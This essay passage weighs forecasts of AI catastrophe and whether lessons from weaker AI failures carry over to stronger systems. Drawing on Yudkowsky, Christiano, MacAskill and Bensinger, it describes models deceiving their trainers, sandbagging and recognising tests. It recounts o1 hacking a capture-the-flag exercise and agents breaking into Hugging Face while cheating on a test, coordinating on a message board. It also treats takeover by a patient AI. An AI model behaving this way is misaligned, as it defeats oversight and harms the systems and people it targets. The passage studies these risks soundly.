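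That goes too far. The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would differ only on the very unlikely events, and roughly 150,000 questions would be enough. A test of only unlikely events would need fewer still. If a forecaster gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the rule of three suggests that the forecaster is exaggerating. But this works only for fairly large exaggerations. A tester would need millions of questions to show that a forecaster was right to say one in a million.

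A good record of forecasting unlikely political events may also reveal little about someone's skill at forecasting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to trusting a brilliant election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens are about to land. They have more trust in forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests, from people who have predicted earlier milestones well. Such a record is better evidence that someone understands how fast AI is improving than that they know whether people will keep control of it.

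The 2022 tournament offers some evidence on whether good forecasters agree. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1 per cent or less. Most therefore agreed that the risk was low, but their estimates could still have differed widely, since that range includes both 1 per cent and one in a million, which is ten thousand times smaller. The superforecasters had also earned their reputations mainly on subjects other than AI, and they gave these estimates at about the time ChatGPT came out. A stricter test would identify the people who best answered AI questions that have since been settled, and compare their estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Close agreement would suggest that understanding recent progress leads people to similar views of the danger, though it would not show that those views were right.

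Organisers of forecasts have also tried rewarding people for predicting what *other* forecasters will say, so that they can be scored without waiting until 2100. On questions about Covid-19 policies, this worked about as well as ordinary scoring. On questions about extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people could copy the published medians from the last tournament. Estimates would then move closer together even if nobody had learned anything.

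Questioning experts more carefully, as SaferAI did in its study, is another possible answer to their criticism. Experts have to give ranges and reasons, which can show that two of them disagree about, say, the number of attackers rather than what each attacker could do. Researchers could then look for evidence on that point. But participants in the tournament were also asked for reasons, and a follow-up study traced many of their disagreements to basic differences in how people see the world, which a better questionnaire is unlikely to settle.

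### Making a decision without a reliable estimate

A government that declines to estimate a risk must still decide what to do about it. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. Judged by average cost alone, the precaution is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 1 in 10,000. In deciding whether to buy it, the government acts as if the chance were above or below that figure.

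How reliable the estimate needs to be depends on the precaution's price. If the tournament's two median estimates applied to this disaster, both would be far above the threshold of 1 in 10,000, and the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters would not affect the decision. If the precaution cost $10 billion, it would be worth buying only if the probability of disaster were above 1 per cent, which lies between the two medians. The government would then have to decide which group to believe, with little evidence to help it choose.

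Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably make extinction more likely. That is also a judgement about the probability of extinction, so it needs the same kind of support they ask for when other people give estimates.

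## Whether failures of weaker AI systems teach about stronger ones

Near misses, red-team findings and replayed conversations all come from AI systems that were too weak to cause a catastrophe. This evidence helps people predict a catastrophe only if lessons from weak systems hold for much stronger ones.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that too few of them will. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplements, such as *Will there be warning shots?* Their case rests on three premises:

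1. Lessons from one system's failures carry over to another only if the two are alike in the relevant way.
2. An AI that could cause an irreversible catastrophe differs in that way from every system that people could safely watch fail.
3. After such a catastrophe there is no second attempt.

If all three are true, experience with safe systems cannot do for AI what crashes did for aviation. Developers would have to succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system that would kill everybody if its aims were wrong. One of his examples of such a system is an AI that can design molecule-sized machines and pay somebody over the internet to combine the ingredients.

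Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, and thinks they could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, complained in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky often shifts from this position to the much stronger claim that people can learn nothing from failures before the critical try. Christiano accepts that there will be a first critical try but expects people to learn a lot before it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that present work is relevant but insufficient. The two sides therefore disagree about how much people can learn in advance and whether it will be enough.

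### Learning from a different kind of system

People can apply a lesson from one machine's failure to a very different machine if they understand why the first one failed. The premise that lessons carry over only between similar systems, which resembles Downer's point about stable aircraft designs, is therefore too strong.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give a good example of a failure in one system that teaches about others. In January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed its crew during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, and found that the cabin's pure oxygen had made the fire worse. The designer of a different spacecraft, or of a diving chamber, could use that lesson about oxygen.

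Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to argue that AI developers are in a much worse position than NASA, which understood every component of its rocket. Training sets the billions of numbers that produce a neural network's behaviour, and nobody can point to the one that corresponds to the worn wire. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes uncommon. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was still a problem in August 2025, months after well-publicised cases in which chatbots had apparently contributed to psychosis and suicide.

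*Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* gives another example, the Titan submersible. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with sensors and told critics that these would warn of a failure. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company recognised this as an emergency. The Titan made a few more deep dives without trouble, then imploded in June 2023, killing everyone on board. The case shows that measurements are of little use to people who cannot interpret them, but it is equally an example of a company ignoring people who understood the danger. OceanGate's own director of marine operations had warned in 2018 that repeated dives could damage the hull, and the company fired him.

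Unlike crash investigators, AI developers can also copy a model that failed, put it back in the same situation and change one thing at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cheats in 40 of 1,000 reruns, but in only 4 of 1,000 when its instructions say that the task may be impossible. The developer has found a cause without understanding the network. Outside investigators could not do this after the Hugging Face break-in, but only because OpenAI had locked the model away.

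Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn enough even from a catastrophe they could undo. They imagine humanity destroying itself with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and then going back to the week before. They think experts might learn a little but would still not know what the AI had been thinking.

The history of scurvy gives some support to both sides. Long before anyone knew of vitamin C, naval surgeons found by experiment that citrus juice cured scurvy, and this saved many lives. But in the 1860s the Royal Navy changed from lemons to limes, whose juice contains much less of the vitamin. Voyages had become short enough to hide the difference until scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition in 1875. A lesson learned purely by trial can be correct and still fail when conditions change, because people do not know which conditions matter. Reruns produce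 this sort of lesson unless researchers can also explain the result.

### Whether gradual progress makes strong systems familiar

The most disputed part of the argument is the premise that dangerous systems differ from all the safe ones. Yudkowsky supports it by pointing out that some failures require a certain level of ability. An AI cannot seriously consider a plan to defeat its makers until it has a chance of succeeding. A developer could stage that situation for a weaker model and train it to behave, but Yudkowsky expects the correction to be shallow and to fail in a much more capable system.

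He also expects that an AI will deliberately behave better than its real aims would suggest, to deceive the people training it. His rough estimate is that if this problem arises about halfway through the sequence of problems, about half of them will appear only after models have started to deceive. Developers could try to create the later problems early and study them, but this would work only if they predicted all the important ones, reproduced them in the right form, and found solutions that also work outside the laboratory.

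Christiano replies that researchers can study deception itself in advance. If they solve it, they will be able to see the later problems as they arise, and if they fail, the deception will be fatal anyway, so the later problems hardly matter. This is a good answer to the worry about the order of the problems, but developers would need to know whether they had solved deception. A method that only seemed to work would be worse than none. In the sandbagging game described earlier, investigators at first misjudged most of the models.

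Christiano objects more broadly that nobody plans to leap from a weak system to an overwhelmingly strong one. Developers keep training models as abilities grow, so each model differs only a little from the last. They also reward models for doing impressive things, which makes it hard for a model to hide a great ability for long. He expects an AI that can do something slightly less impressive to appear before one that can design molecular machines.

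The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection in his 2025 review of the book, which Bensinger quotes at length. MacAskill thinks the first task is to align a system somewhat below human level, meaning get it to pursue the aims people intend, rather than to align a superintelligence. People would then use that system's help to align a slightly stronger one, and so on.

Gradual progress helps much more if developers can detect and repair failures along the way than if the failures stay hidden. Suppose superintelligence is ten generations away, and developers have a 5 per cent chance of failing to align each generation. If any failure ruined everything after it, they would have about a 60 per cent chance of getting through all ten. If they noticed and repaired nine out of ten failures before building the next generation, the chance would be about 95 per cent.

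Bensinger replies that failures may stay hidden until it is too late, even if progress is gradual. He compares a developer who trusts gradual progress to a ruler who thinks a general can never stage a coup because he receives only one new soldier a day. The general will eventually have enough soldiers, and his behaviour before then is not a reliable guide to what he will do afterwards.

The analogy is strong, but it depends on the general being patient. Suppose he needs 1,000 soldiers and gains one a day. A disloyal general who knows this will behave exactly like a loyal one for 999 days, so his good conduct is no evidence of loyalty. But if each day he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly thinking he is strong enough, he has a 63 per cent chance of acting too soon. After 999 quiet days, an observer who began at even odds should then put the chance that he is disloyal at 27 per cent.

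AI models so far have mostly resembled the careless general. The agents that attacked Hugging Face planned the attack on a message board that their developer could read. Because developers run so many copies of each model, even a very small chance that one copy acts too soon should eventually produce an incident. But the copies share the same judgement, so they may all wait for the same reason. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that models are getting better at telling a test from reality. As that continues, a record without incidents becomes weaker evidence that a model has good aims.

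Bensinger adds that a smooth rise in ability need not cause a smooth rise in danger. For example, a harmful plan might succeed only if 20 steps in a row go right, with no chance to recover from an error.

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Someone who measured the separate steps of a plan could forecast a rise in danger that would seem sudden to an observer who counted only completed plans, because almost none would have been completed before then. This supports risk models like SaferAI's, provided that someone has listed the right steps.

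The two sides also argue from evolution. Yudkowsky observes that natural selection "trained" humans to have as many descendants as possible, and that this seemed to work until people became clever enough to invent contraception. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a closer comparison, because AI developers, like breeders, shape their models on purpose. He suspects that humans carefully bred for friendliness would stay friendly across the present range of human abilities, but might not far beyond it. Both comparisons are weak evidence about neural networks, which researchers can now study directly.

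There is no agreed way to quantify these arguments. One commenter on *The Problem*, a LessWrong post about the danger of superintelligent AI, estimated that three years of working with nearly human-level systems would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. Bensinger compares slow progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff and fast progress to driving off a 2,000-foot one. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that work on weaker systems, done with those systems' help, will be insufficient. He is right that the argument does not justify near-certainty, but it does show that success with weaker systems does not prove that stronger ones are safe.

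### Whether there would be a second attempt

If an AI kills everyone, nobody can try again. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky about this, and also thinks AI systems could suddenly and permanently remove humanity from power. The premise that there is no second try is open to question only if a dangerous system might fail without causing either outcome.

Christiano thinks that by the time an AI could easily overpower humanity with exotic technology, other AI systems will probably have either caused a catastrophe by more ordinary means or greatly advanced human research. If they had advanced research, people would have stronger defences, and might survive an AI's attempt to overpower them and learn from it.

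MacAskill also suggested that a misaligned AI might dislike risk and prefer a deal with humans to a gamble on seizing power. Bensinger answered that seizing power is not always the riskier choice, because people left in control might build a rival AI. He also expected that an AI would have no reason to keep its promises once it no longer needed to. These replies show only that a deal could fail.

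People might also learn from a smaller disaster that a weaker AI causes first. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this may happen but doubt that people would draw the right conclusion. If a terrorist made a biological weapon with an AI's help, developers might say that the solution was a more capable AI that could recognise such requests. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that governments did not ban the riskiest research on making viruses more dangerous after Covid-19, even though scientists still debate whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak. They wrote this a year before the Hugging Face break-in, after which OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its monitoring. That was more of a response than they had come to expect, though it came from the company that the break-in embarrassed.

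### What has carried over from one model to the next

New models have often failed in the same ways as their predecessors. When OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, assuming GPT-5.2's rates was about as accurate as simulating the new model. Some failures have lasted much longer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, hacked its way to a solution in a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in which players break into computers to find hidden text. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while cheating on another hacking test.

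The later failure was the same kind as o1's, but it differed in form and scale. Someone who had studied o1 closely could have predicted that later models would look for ways round such a test, but it would have been much harder to predict that about 700 agents would organise themselves on a message board to do it.

Other failures have appeared only with new tools or abilities, and they are missing from the older record because older systems had no opportunity to fail in these ways. Calculator hacking, which OpenAI had not seen before GPT-5.1, involved a browser. A chatbot that can only write text cannot submit a visa application to the State Department.

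Developers could learn a lot by giving an older model the newer model's tools and seeing whether it fails in the same way. This would separate the effects of new tools from those of new abilities. If the older model does fail in the same way, developers could have found the failure earlier, and they could look for others like it by testing each new tool on an old model first. If only the newer model fails, something about its greater ability contributed to the failure, which is the kind of change that Yudkowsky's argument predicts. The experiment is inexpensive by the standards of AI development and only requires keeping old models available.

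Neither persistent failures nor new ones show whether a dangerous system would resemble the safe ones. Persistent failures show that lessons carry over between models, but all of those models are too weak to take control of anything. New failures show that the record is incomplete, but people survived every one of them and could study it, as Christiano would expect. Neither group will include an event that only a very capable system could cause.

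Evidence about the pace of progress is similarly indirect. Bensinger recounts that Christiano put the probability of a sudden leap to superintelligence at 30 per cent in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, and he did lose it. Faster progress than a gradualist expected is a reason to take sudden leaps more seriously. But it doesn't show whether stronger systems will fail in the same ways as weaker ones, because new failures could appear even if abilities grew steadily, and the old failures could stay much the same after a leap.

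### How quickly a record expires

Airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but OpenAI released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in less than five months. By the time people have used a model long enough to discover its rare failures, most of them may be using its successor.

Old records lose their value gradually. Suppose a developer runs each generation of agents on a million relevant tasks and sees no serious failure. If every generation were identical, then after ten generations the rule of three would put the upper bound at 0.3 failures per million tasks. If instead each generation's record is worth half as much as the next one's, because the models have changed, the records are worth 1 million + 500,000 + 250,000 tasks and so on, which never adds up to 2 million. The bound therefore stays above 1.5 failures per million tasks, however many generations are tested. The developer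 can get it below that only by testing each model more or by changing the models less.

A record of older models' failures may no longer predict how often newer models fail, but it can still be useful as a list of things to look for. The rate at which GPT-5.2 misstated a tool's results was a poor guide to the rate for GPT-5.4. However, once people know that agents can turn a software service into a message board, they can check for this in every later model.

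Records of AI failures may soon go out of date faster. MacAskill, who is more optimistic than Yudkowsky, thinks that once AI systems have fully taken over AI research, the field will probably make three to five years of progress in one year. At that pace, a three-month-old model would be as out of date as a model that is 9 to 15 months old today. He also sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a much larger acceleration. So even on his view, people would have the least time to study each model when the models were becoming most dangerous.

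### Testing continuity in time

Developers could test whether failures carry over to stronger models by using only evidence from earlier models to forecast a new model's failures before its release. They would predict which kinds of failure it will have, how often they will occur and which old fixes will still work. Accurate forecasts would be evidence that failures carry over, especially if the new model was much more capable than the last. A serious kind of failure with no trace in earlier models, even when researchers went back and looked for it with the same tools, would be evidence against this. So would a fix that suddenly stopped working after several generations.

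OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 were a small test of this kind, and developers could run a larger one with every release. The results would come soon enough to improve predictions of common failures, but it would take much longer to rule out a rare release where failures don't carry over as expected. If they carried over as expected through 20 releases in a row, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance that they wouldn't at the next one would still be about 14 per cent. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent would take about 300 releases in a row, or 50 years at one every two months. Several developers could reach that number faster by combining their results, but they use similar methods, so their models might all depart from the pattern together.

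Even 300 releases would all predate any model that could seize power. To learn how a model would act if it could, researchers could try to convince one that it had a real opportunity and see what it did. They would learn a lot from bad behaviour, but little from good behaviour if the model had recognised the test, as capable models increasingly do.

There may not be much time to learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky expects that within two years of one developer being able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too, so caution by the leader would only delay the danger. Christiano expects a fairly short gap between weak systems and very strong ones. He adds that companies can build profitable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to learn what they could from weaker systems.

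Developers could gain time by keeping each model in use longer and making smaller changes between models. Aircraft manufacturers did much the same when they gave up attractive new designs so that their experience with earlier ones would stay relevant. An AI developer that did this alone would risk losing customers to rivals.
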